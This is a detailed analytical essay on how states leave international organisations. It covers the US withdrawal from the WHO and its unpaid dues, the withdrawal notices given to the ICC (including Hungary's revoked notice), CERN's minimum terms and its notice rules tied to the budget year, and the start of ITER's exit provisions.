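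In the year after its second notice, the United States stopped funding the WHO and withdrew all its personnel, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). By the effective date it owed $260.6 million, half for 2024 and half for 2025. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* gives the debt as $278 million, and Health Policy Watch gives it as about $280 million. The 2024 half was already overdue when Trump took office because the Biden administration, though friendlier to the WHO, had not paid it. If it had paid on time, the Trump administration would have had only the 2025 dues to withhold.

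The State Department said that it would make no payment before leaving. One of its officials denied that the law made payment a condition of withdrawal, according to *US withdraws from the World Health Organization*, a Reuters report in Prothom Alo. The joint resolution gives no deadline for payment, which leaves some room for that reading. But the payment duty comes directly after the right to withdraw and opens with the words "Provided, however", the usual way to attach a condition. The Congressional Research Service had read it as a condition in 2020, writing in *Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* that the United States had to meet its obligations before withdrawal could become effective.

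It is less clear which dues the condition covers. It mentions only the "current fiscal year", so on a narrow reading the 2024 dues are an ordinary debt that does not affect the right to leave. On a wide reading, the condition might also cover dues for the period after the effective date. The WHO has noted that the phrase could include part or all of 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US to officially exit WHO despite unpaid fees totaling $260M*.

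### What the WHO did about the debt

In his January 2026 report, Tedros told the members that they did not have to accept the American withdrawal until the United States paid. In an angry statement, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the WHO had kept the American flag that had flown outside its Geneva headquarters. In a milder statement two days after the effective date, the WHO (2026) regretted the notice and referred the issues to the Executive Board and then the Assembly.

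WHO members were reluctant to debate the American withdrawal. Only Israel commented on it at the Board's meeting in February, according to Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026). In May the Assembly's budget committee agreed without debate to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 if the dues for 2024 and 2025 are still unpaid. The decision did not directly address membership, but only members have voting rights that can be suspended. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, told Health Policy Watch that the WHO considers the United States a member until it pays.

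Suspending voting rights works on states that want to take part. Iran faced the same penalty and paid enough of its arrears to keep its vote. The United States sent nobody to the 2026 Assembly, its first absence ever according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*, so suspension takes away a vote it was not using.

A court also seems unlikely to order payment. Lawrence Gostin, who directs a global health law institute at Georgetown University, called the unpaid exit a clear violation of American law but told Reuters that Trump was "highly likely to get away with it". The Congressional Research Service had warned in 2020 that American judges might refuse to rule on the president's power to leave. The remaining penalty is damage to the country's reputation. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, argue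 that investors and other governments may trust a state less once it has left an organisation. Any such loss of trust would come slowly and would not add money to the WHO's budget.

### Cuts during the notice year

The WHO had a year to adjust to the American departure, but the United States did not pay its dues during that time. It had provided around 18 per cent of the WHO's total funding. Within weeks of the notice, the WHO's Executive Board proposed lowering the base budget for 2026–27 from $5.3 billion to $4.9 billion, as VOV World reported. The final budget was $4.2 billion, 21 per cent below the original plan.

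The WHO also halved its management team and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff by the middle of 2026. In January 2026 it was still about $1 billion short for the two-year budget, according to Fletcher. News reports blame the American departure, and the cut is close in size to the American share. But other funders were also spending less on global health, so the departure may not explain all of it.

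Some practical cooperation survived. American government scientists took part in the 2025 consultation that chooses the strains for the seasonal flu vaccine, for example.

The WHO made most of these decisions before the withdrawal took effect, so revoking the notice would not have undone them. Even if Trump had changed his mind in the last week of the notice year, the United States would have remained in an organisation that had already cut its programmes and lost much of its staff.

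### How other states leave

Non-payment during a notice period seems to be unusual. In a 2019 study, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas examined 493 intergovernmental organisations since 1945 and found about 200 withdrawals. They say in a footnote that most states keep paying their dues until they have officially left. They give no count, so this is weaker evidence than their statistical results, but it suggests that the American record at the WHO is not typical of departing members.

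A later, larger dataset in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) records 488 exits across 534 organisations since 1914. Of these, 387 were voluntary withdrawals, or three or four a year worldwide, and the rest were suspensions by other members. The dataset relies mainly on press reports because no central register of membership changes exists, and it may have missed some quiet departures from small bodies. Most organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year, so the American terms at the WHO are at the long end of the normal range.

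In both studies, the states that leave tend to have policies that have drifted away from the other members'. The later study also finds that states losing relative power are more likely to leave, because they expect their bargaining position to worsen. Neither study finds nationalism to be a main cause. A powerful state's exit also makes other exits more likely. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states followed within five years. So far, only Argentina has followed the United States out of the WHO.

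By some calculations, about 90 per cent of threats to withdraw come to nothing, but some succeed. In 2018 Trump moved to leave the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail, because he thought its rates favoured China. The other members agreed to lower American costs, and he dropped the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. His demand was specific, and the members could meet it. At the WHO, he abandoned his own 30-day deadline in 2020. Tedros repeatedly asked the United States to reconsider during the second notice year, but by its end a senior American health official was saying that the government had no plans to rejoin or even attend as an observer.

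The United States may return, as about half of departing states do. It rejoined UNESCO in 2003 and 2023, and will leave it again on 31 December 2026. A president wanting to rejoin the WHO in 2029 could probably rely on the 1948 joint resolution, much as earlier presidents relied on old statutes to rejoin UNESCO and the International Labour Organization.

The unpaid debt might even give that president a shorter route. If payment is a condition of leaving, the American withdrawal has arguably never taken effect, and the next government could still revoke the notice. The WHO has kept this possibility open with a standing note on its website that describes the notification as pending before its governing bodies. The United States would owe the dues that build up in the meantime. If the yearly bill stayed at $130.3 million, the debt would pass $650 million by the end of 2028, although the Soviet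 Union and its allies settled theirs for a fraction of what they owed.

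## The International Criminal Court: Hungary's withdrawal stopped four days before it took effect

Members of the International Criminal Court (ICC) have a written right to leave, which WHO members lack. The Court, based in The Hague, tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It had 125 member states in May 2026. Its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, entered into force in July 2002, and in the next 23 years only four states gave notice of withdrawal. Eight more have done so since June 2025. Of the twelve, two have left, seven are still in their notice periods, and three revoked their notices, including Hungary, which did so four days before its withdrawal was due to take effect.

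### The rules of Article 127

Under Article 127 of the Rome Statute, a member withdraws by writing to the UN Secretary-General, the depositary. Membership ends one year after he receives the notice, or on a later date if the notice names one. The United Nations (2025) quoted this rule in full in *Hungary*, which told the other members of the Hungarian notice. The statute sets no minimum participation term, so a state could join and give notice the next day. Article 127 does not mention revocation, so Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice until the withdrawal takes effect.

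A state that has left must still pay the dues it built up as a member, according to Libnanews' *Tajikistan notifies withdrawal of ICC* (2026), and must cooperate with investigations and prosecutions that began before its withdrawal took effect. The Court may finish any matter already before it. *Venezuela to withdraw from International Criminal Court* (2026) reports that when Venezuela announced its exit, the Court repeated that a departing state "remains bound by obligations that arose whilst it was a State Party".

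These surviving obligations matter most to governments that leave to escape the Court. Burundi's membership ended on 27 October 2017, two days after the judges authorised an investigation into crimes there. President Rodrigo Duterte took the Philippines out in March 2019. Six years later, Philippine police arrested him and handed him to the Court over killings that dated from the years of membership. The Court had kept its jurisdiction over those killings, but it needed a willing government to make the arrest. The government had said for years that it would not cooperate, and it acted only after Duterte's family had fallen out with his successor.

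### Hungary's year of notice

On 3 April 2025 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, arrived in Hungary for a four-day visit. The Court had issued a warrant for his arrest, which obliged its members to detain him. Hungary did not detain him, and during the visit Viktor Orbán's government announced that the country would leave the Court. Orbán had signed the Rome Statute in 1999, according to DT Next's *Hungary's parliament votes to remain member of International Criminal Court*.

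Parliament passed a withdrawal law on 20 May, and the depositary received the notice on 2 June, 60 days after the announcement. Hungary's membership was therefore due to end on 2 June 2026. The president of the Assembly of States Parties, where the Court's members meet, said she hoped the withdrawal would be "just a brief pause".

Orbán lost Hungary's parliamentary election on 12 April 2026 to Péter Magyar's Tisza party, which won a two-thirds majority. Magyar promised that month that Hungary would stay in the Court. On election day, 51 days remained before membership lapsed, and he spent more than half of them waiting to take office.

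| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since taking office | Days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | Tisza wins the election | – | 51 |
| 9 May | New parliament meets and elects Magyar prime minister | 0 | 24 |
| 12 May | Ministers take their oaths | 3 | 21 |
| 22 May | Magyar announces the government's decision to stay | 13 | 11 |
| 27 May | Parliament passes the law revoking the withdrawal | 18 | 6 |
| 29 May | President has signed the law; government notifies the depositary | 20 | 4 |
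| 2 June | Membership would have ended | 24 | 0 |

Justice minister Márta Görög submitted the bill, which parliament passed in an exceptional procedure by 133 votes to 37, with five abstentions, according to D&T's *Parliament Revokes Hungary's Withdrawal from ICC* (2026). Hungary had also given notice that it was leaving a related treaty on the Court's privileges and immunities. It withdrew both notices on the same day, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Hungarian Parliamentarians Vote to Support the International Criminal Court* (2026). On 1 June the Court welcomed the revocation, which had taken effect immediately, so Hungary's membership never lapsed.

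### Why revocation took twenty days

International law did not require most of these steps. In principle Magyar could have written to the depositary on 9 May, just as Joe Biden cancelled the American notice to the WHO on his first day in office. Instead, the new government reversed the withdrawal by law, as Orbán's government had used a law to withdraw. A letter without parliament's backing would have been quicker, but it would have invited a dispute at home over whether Magyar had the power to send it.

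The longest gap was the ten days between the ministers taking their oaths and the government announcing its decision. Parliament then took five days, and the president's signature and the notification took two more. A new cabinet has other urgent business, and Magyar's may have known it had time.

Hungary's new government also had advantages that other governments might lack. bne IntelliNews' *Hungary's new government formed in record time* (2026) reported that the cabinet took office 30 days after the election, the fastest handover since Hungary became a democracy. Parliamentary committees questioned the ministers for only two days. One party controlled two-thirds of the seats, so the government had no coalition partner to persuade. President Tamás Sulyok, whom Orbán's majority had elected in 2024, signed the law within two days. A Hungarian president can instead send a law back to parliament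 or refer it to the Constitutional Court, and either could easily have used up the four days that remained.

If Hungary had missed the deadline, it would have had to join again. The Rome Statute enters into force for a new member on the first day of the month after the 60th day following ratification. Ukraine, for example, ratified on 25 October 2024 and became a member on 1 January 2025, according to the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. If Hungary had ratified again on 5 June 2026, it would have returned on 1 September, after 91 days outside. The penalty for missing the deadline would have been small, because any state can join the Court and existing members cannot attach new conditions.

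### If Orbán had given notice sooner

If notice had been received on 3 April 2025, the day of the announcement, Hungary would have left on 3 April 2026, nine days before the election and 36 days before Magyar took office. The table compares that date with two later ones.

| Notice received | Membership ends | Margin | Position of the new government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2025, day of the announcement | 3 April 2026 | −36 days | Could only seek re-entry |
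| 20 May 2025, day the withdrawal law passed | 20 May 2026 | +11 days | Could revoke, but only in about half the time it took |
| 2 June 2025, actual date | 2 June 2026 | +24 days | Revoked with four days left |

Parliament passed the withdrawal law 47 days after the announcement, and the government's notice reached the depositary 13 days later. Orbán's party had a large majority and could probably have moved faster, but it had little reason to hurry in the spring of 2025, when the election was a year away and the government presumably expected to win.

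The middle row shows why a positive margin may not be enough. On 20 May 2026 Magyar had been prime minister for 11 days and had not yet announced his decision on the Court. He would surely have acted sooner if the deadline had been earlier, and perhaps sent a letter before the law was passed. But a new government needs some minimum time to revoke a notice, and a drafter who aims for a margin of a week or two is relying on everything going well.

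### Whether Hungary met its duties

In July 2025 a panel of the Court's judges found that Hungary had broken its obligations before it gave notice, because it should have provisionally arrested Netanyahu during his visit in April. The judges noted that Hungary would remain bound by the Rome Statute until 2 June 2026 (Assembly of States Parties, 2025), and they referred the case to the Assembly, which invited a Hungarian representative to answer the finding. The Court has no police force, and its main response to such a breach is to report it to the other members.

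There is less evidence about the notice year, because the judges' finding covers only 3 to 6 April 2025, two months before the notice period began. In October 2025 Hungary's foreign minister promised that Vladimir Putin, who is also under a Court arrest warrant, could enter the country for a planned summit with Donald Trump. The summit never took place, so Hungary did not have to choose between the promise and its duty to arrest him. The promise still suggests that Orbán's government felt no more bound by that duty during the notice year than it had when Netanyahu visited.

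The notice year therefore kept Hungary legally a member but probably secured little cooperation with arrests while Orbán was in power. This lack of cooperation mattered less to the Court than the lost dues did to the WHO, because the Court can continue its other work when a state refuses to arrest a visitor.

### The Gambia and South Africa in 2017

Two other members had revoked notices before Hungary did, both in early 2017.

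The Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, gave notice of withdrawal on 10 November 2016. Africanews' *ICC exit* (2017) reported that his government had derided the Court as the "International Caucasian Court", claiming that it pursued only Africans. Three weeks later Jammeh lost an election to Adama Barrow. Jammeh refused to step down, and Barrow took his oath in Senegal on 19 January 2017. On 10 February the new government told the depositary that it had reviewed the decision and was rescinding the notice "with immediate effect". The Gambia would otherwise have left the Court on 10 November 2017.

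Barrow had 295 days to revoke his country's notice and Magyar had 24, but their governments took almost the same time, revoking 22 and 20 days after each leader took office. Barrow had no urgent deadline and had just come through a crisis in which his predecessor refused to leave, while Magyar had an urgent deadline but no such crisis. Two cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a government that does not revoke a notice on its first day will probably need about three weeks.

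In South Africa the same government gave notice and revoked it. The depositary received the notice on 19 October 2016. One of the government's complaints was that three of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council did not belong to the Court, which it thought damaged the Court's credibility. On 22 February 2017 the High Court ruled unanimously that parliament had to approve the exit first, and ordered the government to rescind the notice. The government did so on 7 March, giving the judgment as the reason in its letter to the depositary.

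South Africa could still have left after the ruling if ministers had won parliament's approval and given notice again, which would have started a new one-year notice period. The judgment delayed withdrawal, and the country's policy then changed. A later government told parliament that it had no current intention to introduce a withdrawal bill, according to the People's Assembly, a South African site that tracks parliament.

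South Africa's judges ruled four months after the notice, and the government revoked the notice 13 days later, with 226 days of the notice year left. If the notice period had been three months, South Africa would have left before the court decided, and there would have been no notice left to cancel.

| State | Notice received | Due to end | Outcome | Days left at revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
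| South Africa | 19 October 2016 | 19 October 2017 | Revoked after a court ruling | 226 |
| Burundi | 27 October 2016 | 27 October 2017 | Left | – |
| The Gambia | 10 November 2016 | 10 November 2017 | Revoked by a new government | 273 |
| Philippines | 17 March 2018 | 17 March 2019 | Left | – |
| Hungary | 2 June 2025 | 2 June 2026 | Revoked by a new government | 4 |

In Burundi and the Philippines, the same president stayed in power throughout the notice year. According to Aguinaldo's *Philippines makes withdrawal from ICC official, submits notice to UN*, the Philippines described its withdrawal in the notice as a "principal stand" against those who "politicize and weaponize human rights". Duterte gave notice less than two years into a six-year term, and his successor took office 1,201 days after the withdrawal took effect. Even a four-year notice period would have ended about three months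 before the handover.

### The seven pending notices

Since June 2026 seven more states have given notice, and all remain members for now.

| State | Notice received | Membership due to end |
|---|---|---|
| Niger | 18 June 2026 | 18 June 2027 |
| Burkina Faso and Mali | 24 June 2026 | 24 June 2027 |
| Venezuela | 24 July 2026 | 24 July 2027 |
| Chad | 27 July 2026 | 27 July 2027 |
| Naoero (called Nauru until July 2026) | After its announcement of 22 September 2026 | One year after receipt |
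| Tajikistan | 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2027 |

Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger announced in September 2025 that they intended to leave, but waited nine months to give notice, according to Amnesty International (2026). If they had given notice at once, they would already be out. Soldiers took power in all three countries between 2020 and 2023, and none has a fixed date for the next government to take office, so the time between withdrawal and a change of government cannot be calculated. Human Rights Watch's *Sahel Countries' Withdrawal From ICC Betrays Victims* (2026) stresses that the three could still reverse course, as The Gambia and Hungary did. In both cases, however, an election had first removed the leader who wanted to leave. The Court has been investigating crimes in Mali since 2013, and under Article 127 it can continue after Mali leaves.

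In December 2025, while Nicolás Maduro was president, Venezuela's parliament voted unanimously to repeal the law that had ratified the Rome Statute. The speaker said the repeal would have immediate effect, according to Reuters' *Venezuelan lawmakers pave way for withdrawal from International Criminal Court* (2025). The repeal had no effect under the treaty because Venezuela had not yet sent written notice to the depositary. The acting government that followed Maduro sent the notice in July 2026. The Court is investigating alleged crimes against humanity in Venezuela's crackdowns on protesters. The United States welcomed the decision to leave.

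Opinio Juris' *Venezuela's Firm and Unwavering Decision to Leave the International Criminal Court* (2026) raises the question of whether an interim government whose legitimacy is in doubt could validly withdraw the country. An elected successor could argue on that basis that Venezuela had never left. It would have a much stronger legal position if it took office and revoked the notice before 24 July 2027.

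Chad explained its decision with the Court's own statistics, noting that nine of the 13 investigations concerned African countries and that six of the seven people in custody faced charges in African cases. Naoero's president, David Adeang, told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his country would leave the Court, hours after President Trump, whose country has never been a member, had urged states to do so, according to Anews' *Naoero president tells UN General Assembly country will withdraw from ICC* (2026).

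Tajikistan, like Hungary, had hosted a man the Court wanted to arrest. Putin made a state visit there in October 2025, and in March 2026 the judges found that Tajikistan had breached its duties by not arresting him. Libnanews cautions that the official documents do not establish that this dispute is why Tajikistan is leaving. The Assembly's leaders have asked Tajikistan to stay and raise its complaints with the other members. If none of the seven revokes its notice and no other state joins or leaves, the Court will have 118 members by the end of November 2027.

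## CERN: a seven-year start, then notice tied to the budget year

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, depends on its members' money more than the International Criminal Court does. Its accelerators take years to build, and if a member withdraws partway through, the others have to cover its share. The CERN Convention, signed in Paris in 1953, therefore originally required members to stay for at least seven years. A 1971 amendment lengthened the notice period and let the members set a separate minimum term for each new machine. Two states have left, Yugoslavia in 1961 and Spain in 1969, and Spain later rejoined.

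### Seven years from the start of the Convention

Under Article XII of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, a member may give notice of withdrawal only after the Convention "has been in force for seven years". It entered into force on 29 September 1954, so no member could give notice before 29 September 1961. Those seven years covered the whole construction of the laboratory's first large accelerator, a proton synchrotron, which was already running by the time they ended.

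The seven years ran from the Convention's entry into force, not from the date each state joined. Austria, which joined in 1959, was bound for about two years, and Spain, which joined in January 1961, for about nine months. Later members have had no minimum term. Slovenia, which joined in June 2025, could have given notice that day and left at the end of 2026. If the seven years had run from its joining date, it would have to wait until June 2032 to give notice and could not leave before the end of 2033. The 1971 amendment rewrote the rest of the exit clause but kept the seven-year term, which had expired almost a decade earlier.

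### Notice and the budget year

A member now gives notice in writing to the President of the CERN Council. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice, or on a later date that the member proposes. CERN's financial year is the calendar year. A member that gives notice on 1 January 2027 therefore leaves on 31 December 2028, after 24 months. A member that gives notice on 31 December 2027 also leaves on 31 December 2028, after 12 months. A member that gives notice a day later, on 1 January 2028, leaves on 31 December 2029.

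The original clause was looser. Under the 1953 text, published by the British government in HMSO's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), notice given in the first nine months of a year took effect at the end of that year, and notice given in the last three months took effect at the end of the next. The table applies both versions to the same dates.

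| Date of notice | Exit under the 1953 text | Exit under the 1971 text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 31 December 2027 (364 days) | 31 December 2028 (730 days) |
| 30 September 2027 | 31 December 2027 (92 days) | 31 December 2028 (458 days) |
| 1 October 2027 | 31 December 2028 (457 days) | 31 December 2028 (457 days) |
| 31 December 2027 | 31 December 2028 (366 days) | 31 December 2028 (366 days) |

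The amendment added twelve months to the delay before withdrawal takes effect, except when a member gives notice between October and December. A government memorandum to the Belgian parliament, the Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi portant approbation des Amendements* (1969), says only that the new wording is simpler and the delay longer.

CERN may have wanted the change because of its budget calendar. The Director-General must submit the estimates for the coming year by 1 September. Under the old rule, a member could give notice on 30 September and leave by 1 January, after the estimates had already included its contribution. Under the new rule, a member must give notice at least a year before its contributions stop, which is at least eight months before the estimates for its first year outside CERN are due.

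The rule protects the budget better than it protects membership against a hostile government. Since every exit falls on 31 December, a state's protection depends on the date its government changes. Suppose a government is due to leave office on 1 June 2030. If it gives notice on 31 December 2028, its country is out five months before the handover. If it gives notice a day later, membership lasts until 31 December 2030, and the next government has 213 days to revoke the notice. The American handover date, 20 January, is almost the worst possible under this rule. The United States is not a member of CERN, but under a treaty with the same clause, a president whose term ended on 20 January 2033 could give notice as late as 31 December 2031, and the withdrawal would take effect 20 days before the term ended.

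The Convention does not mention revoking a withdrawal notice. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies only to treaties concluded after it took effect in 1980, so a government that changed its mind would have to rely on the rule in its Article 68 as custom. The other members would have little reason to object, because they would keep a contributor.

### Minimum terms for single programmes

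CERN divides its work into programmes, usually built around one machine. Each member tells the Council which programmes it will join and pays only for those. It must belong to at least one "basic" programme to remain a member. Since 1971 the Council has been able to set a minimum participation term for any programme, under Article III(4).

The CERN Council may set "a minimum initial period of participation" in a programme, together with a limit on what the programme may spend in that period. This requires the approval of two-thirds of all member states, including two-thirds of those in the programme. Subject to the minimum period, a member may leave a programme at any time, under the same year-end rule that applies to leaving CERN. The full text is in *Verdrag tot oprichting van een Europese Organisatie voor kernfysisch onderzoek* (1969), published in Tractatenblad, the Dutch official treaty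 series. The copy on CERN's website is missing a line, so a departing member appears to write to "the President of the financial year".

Once the Council has fixed the period and the limit, it can change either only if no participating state votes against the change. A new government that wants its country out early cannot get the period shortened if even one partner objects, and the partners cannot lengthen the period or raise the spending limit if that government objects. The Council can also cap the percentage of a programme's annual cost that any one member pays, and a single participant can likewise block a change to that cap. A government that joins can therefore work out in advance the most it will have to pay during the minimum period. The 1953 text had a fixed cap of 25 per cent, but only for the basic programme.

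A member cannot avoid a programme's minimum term by leaving CERN, because the right to withdraw under Article XII is subject to Article III(4). The 1953 text let members stay out of "supplementary" programmes but set no minimum term for those that joined.

The English and French texts differ slightly on when a member may give notice. The English makes the right to give notice "subject to" the minimum period, which could mean that a member may give notice during the period as long as it leaves afterwards. The French allows notice only after the period has expired. If the period ended in February 1979, a member could give notice in 1978 and leave on 31 December 1979 under the looser English reading, but could not leave until 31 December 1980 under the French text. The two texts are equally authoritative, and the French rule is probably right because it is compatible with both.

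### The eight years of the 300 GeV programme

The members wrote Article III(4) with a proton synchrotron of about 300 GeV (giga-electronvolts, a unit of particle energy) in mind. Physicists wanted this machine in the 1960s, and it would be more than ten times as powerful as the one CERN had. It seemed to need a second laboratory in another country, but the 1953 Convention provided for only one. *The difficult decision, taken in the 1960s* (Pestre, 1992) describes how the Council chose to amend the Convention and keep a single organisation. The Council preserved the principle that members choose their programmes, so that one or two reluctant states could not block a machine that the others wanted.

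The Council adopted the new text in December 1967 with no votes against, though West Germany, Spain and the Scandinavian countries abstained. An amendment took effect 30 days after every member had accepted it in writing, so any member could delay it by not responding. According to the treaty record in UK Parliament's *Amendments to the Convention recommended for acceptance by the Council*, Britain accepted first, in May 1969, and Sweden last, on 18 December 1970. The longer notice period and the programme terms entered into force on 17 January 1971, more than three years after the Council had agreed on them.

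The Belgian memorandum to parliament stated that accepting the amendments created no obligation, not even a moral one, to help build the 300 GeV machine. So governments first agreed to a rule that allowed long commitments and later decided whether to make one.

The second decision was much harder. John Adams, who led the project, recalled in the conference paper *The European 300 GeV Programme* (1971) that six states were ready to join at the end of 1969 and five of them were offering sites. He gives several reasons why the Council still could not decide. Growth in national science budgets had fallen from around 15 per cent a year to a few per cent, and several members found the machine too expensive. A second laboratory would have meant running down the first. The Americans were already well ahead with a similar machine, and choosing one of the five sites would have offended the other four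 states.

In 1970 Adams's group proposed building the machine beside the existing laboratory and using the old accelerator to feed it. This halved the cost, brought the first experiments forward from the ninth year to the sixth and removed the quarrel over sites. Seven states supported the plan in December 1970. The Council thought this too few and adjourned until February, when the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway joined. On 19 February 1971, 33 days after the amended Convention took effect, the Council approved the programme with ten of its twelve members taking part, all but Denmark and Greece.

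Europhysics News (1976) describes an eight-year construction programme with a ceiling of 1,150 million Swiss francs at 1971 prices, or about 144 million a year. Article III(4) pairs a spending limit with a minimum period of participation, so the ten states were presumably bound for the same eight years. If so, a participant could first have given notice in February 1979 and left on 31 December 1980, almost ten years after approval.

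This term would have outlasted a change of government in Britain and a change back, which the four years of the Paris Agreement could not have done. The Conservative government that joined in 1971 lost power to Labour in March 1974. As far as is known, Labour had no plan to leave, but if it had wanted to, it could not have given notice before February 1979, and it lost office that May. The incoming Conservatives would then have had 607 days to revoke the notice.

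The machine, which CERN named the Super Proton Synchrotron, reached 400 GeV in June 1976, well within the eight years, so the minimum term covered its construction.

CERN's flexibility also let a government refuse to pay for one large project without giving up its membership. Britain dropped out of the 300 GeV project in 1968 but stayed in CERN, then joined a version costing half as much at the end of 1970. The Conservatives had replaced Labour in the meantime, so it is hard to say whether the lower cost or the change of government mattered more.

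### What happens if a member stops paying

A minimum term obliges a member to keep paying, but the Convention has only two remedies if it does not. The first is that a member loses its vote when its arrears exceed its contributions for the current and previous years, unless two-thirds of all members decide that the arrears were beyond its control.

This remedy is too slow for a member that is already leaving. Suppose a state with no earlier debts gives notice on 1 January 2027 and pays nothing more. When it leaves on 31 December 2028, it owes exactly two years' contributions, but the rule applies only to a member that owes more than that. The state could therefore vote on CERN's budget throughout those two years without contributing to it.

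Under Article XIII, the second remedy, a member that fails to fulfil its obligations ceases to be a member if two-thirds of all member states so decide. The threat of expulsion may put pressure on a state that has fallen behind but wants to stay. Expulsion gives a hostile government a faster exit than Article XII does, but only if the other members agree. They may prefer to keep the state as a member while its debt grows, as the WHO has done with the United States.

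A departing member also gives up its share of any surplus left when a programme ends, which goes to the states then taking part in proportion to their total payments. Those states must also cover any deficit, so leaving before an old machine closes at a loss could save a member money. The Convention does not oblige a departing member to keep paying for construction after its exit. The agreement on the fusion project ITER copied CERN's year-end rule but added such a duty.

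### Yugoslavia and Spain

Yugoslavia, one of the twelve founding members, left in 1961, the year the minimum term expired. Lack of money is the usual explanation. Notice became possible on 29 September 1961, and only notice given by 30 September could take effect that December. Unless the other members released it early, Yugoslavia must have given notice on one of those two days. If it had given notice on 1 October, it would have owed contributions for another year.

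The clause probably kept Yugoslavia in until then, but it could not solve the country's lack of money. CERN had 14 members at the time, and the other 13 stayed when the term ran out, although they were then bound only for the next year or so.

Spain joined in 1961 and left in 1969, again mainly over the cost. The amended Convention was not yet in force, so the old clause applied and Spain could have left on as little as three months' notice. A seven-year term counted from its own joining would have made little difference, because it would have run out in January 1968. Spain was one of the members that abstained on the new text in 1967, and it does not appear among the twelve states that accepted it. Once Spain left, the other members no longer needed its acceptance to bring the slower withdrawal rules into force.

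For a member that is short of money but not hostile, a smaller contribution would have been a better answer than a longer notice period. Contributions follow national income, and even the 1953 text let the Council reduce a member's share in "special circumstances". According to the Belgian memorandum, such circumstances, especially economic ones, were hard to define and prove. The amended text therefore names low income per head as one of them, an idea borrowed from the convention of the European space research organisation. The amendment, which came too late for both countries, obliges the Council to consider a poor member's case but not to grant a reduction.

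### Britain in the 1980s and Austria in 2009

The British government reviewed its membership in the mid-1980s, while CERN was building the Large Electron–Positron Collider. Members share a budget set in Swiss francs, so a weak pound raised the cost of Britain's share, and scientists in other fields complained that particle physics was taking too much of the national research budget. In 1985, a committee led by the molecular biologist John Kendrew recommended staying in CERN but cutting British spending on particle physics by about a quarter. The CERN Council later commissioned an outside review of the laboratory's spending, led by the French physicist Anatole Abragam, and Britain stayed.

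Britain could get the other members' attention without giving notice, since they all knew how soon it could leave. If no minimum term applied to the new collider, notice given in June 1985 would have ended British membership on 31 December 1986, two and a half years before the machine first ran. A longer delay between notice and exit would have weakened the threat, and with it some of the pressure on CERN to economise. Members that see this pressure as useful will therefore resist a longer delay.

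Austria came closer to leaving, but reversed its decision faster. On 7 May 2009 the science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would leave CERN at the end of 2010. Membership cost about €20 million a year, which he said took up most of what Austria could spend on international research bodies, and he wanted to use the money elsewhere. Physicists protested in Austria and abroad. On 18 May the chancellor, Werner Faymann, from the other coalition party, declared that Austria would stay.

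Article XII's only effect was to set the exit date Hahn gave, which is the date for any notice sent in 2009. Faymann overruled his minister after 11 days, when the exit was still more than 19 months away, so even a three-month notice period would have left him time. If he had agreed with Hahn, the clause would have let their government complete the withdrawal, since the next Austrian government took office in December 2013, almost three years after the planned exit.

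Both governments were weighing costs and neither was hostile to CERN itself, so the cases are weak evidence of how the clause would work against a government that wanted to wreck the project. They do suggest that a laboratory with scientists in every member state has defenders in those countries who act long before the legal deadline.

### Paying to join and to return

Spain came back in 1983. Returning to CERN is harder than returning to the International Criminal Court. A former member needs the unanimous agreement of current members and, under Article VII, must make a special contribution towards the capital costs CERN has already incurred in the programmes it joins, on top of its share of future costs. The Council sets the amount by a two-thirds majority of all members, and the money reduces the other members' contributions.

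The 1953 text required this payment from any state that joined after 1954. The amended text also requires it from existing members that enter a programme after it has started, so if Denmark or Greece had joined the 300 GeV programme late, they would have had to pay towards the work already done. Without such a rule, each government would save money by waiting to join until the others had built a working machine.

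The Convention does not distinguish between new and returning members. When Spain returned, the Super Proton Synchrotron had been running for more than six years, and Spain had paid nothing towards building it. The Convention does not credit a state for what it paid during an earlier membership, but the Council could take those payments into account, since no formula fixes the amount owed on joining.

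The buy-in makes leaving for a few years less profitable. A state that withdraws during construction and rejoins when the machine is ready may have to pay much of the capital cost it avoided, so it is certain to save only its share of the running costs in between. This should deter a government that expects its country to return, but a hostile government has no such expectation. It keeps the savings, while a later government that wants to rejoin would have to pay any buy-in and persuade every existing member to agree.

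## ITER: ten years without exit and construction costs that survive it

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, according to Nuclear Engineering International. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building it with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, through which the EU states take part. The ITER Agreement of 2006 has the same year-end rule for withdrawals as the CERN Convention, but its other terms are stricter. No member could give notice for the first ten years, Euratom may not leave at all, and any other member that leaves must still pay its share of the construction cost.

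### The first ten years

The seven parties signed the Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006, along with a temporary arrangement that let work begin before they had all ratified the Agreement. The arrangement was far easier to leave than the Agreement. A party could withdraw on 120 days' written notice, and until then it had to follow the Agreement only as far as its own laws allowed. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006) contains both texts.

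The temporary arrangement lasted 337 days. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) entered into force on 24 October 2007, 30 days after the last of the seven members had ratified it. Because all seven had to ratify first, any one of them could have prevented the ten-year minimum term from starting, and the term began for all of them on the same day. A state that joined now would have no minimum term unless the ITER Council, where the members meet, made one a condition of entry.

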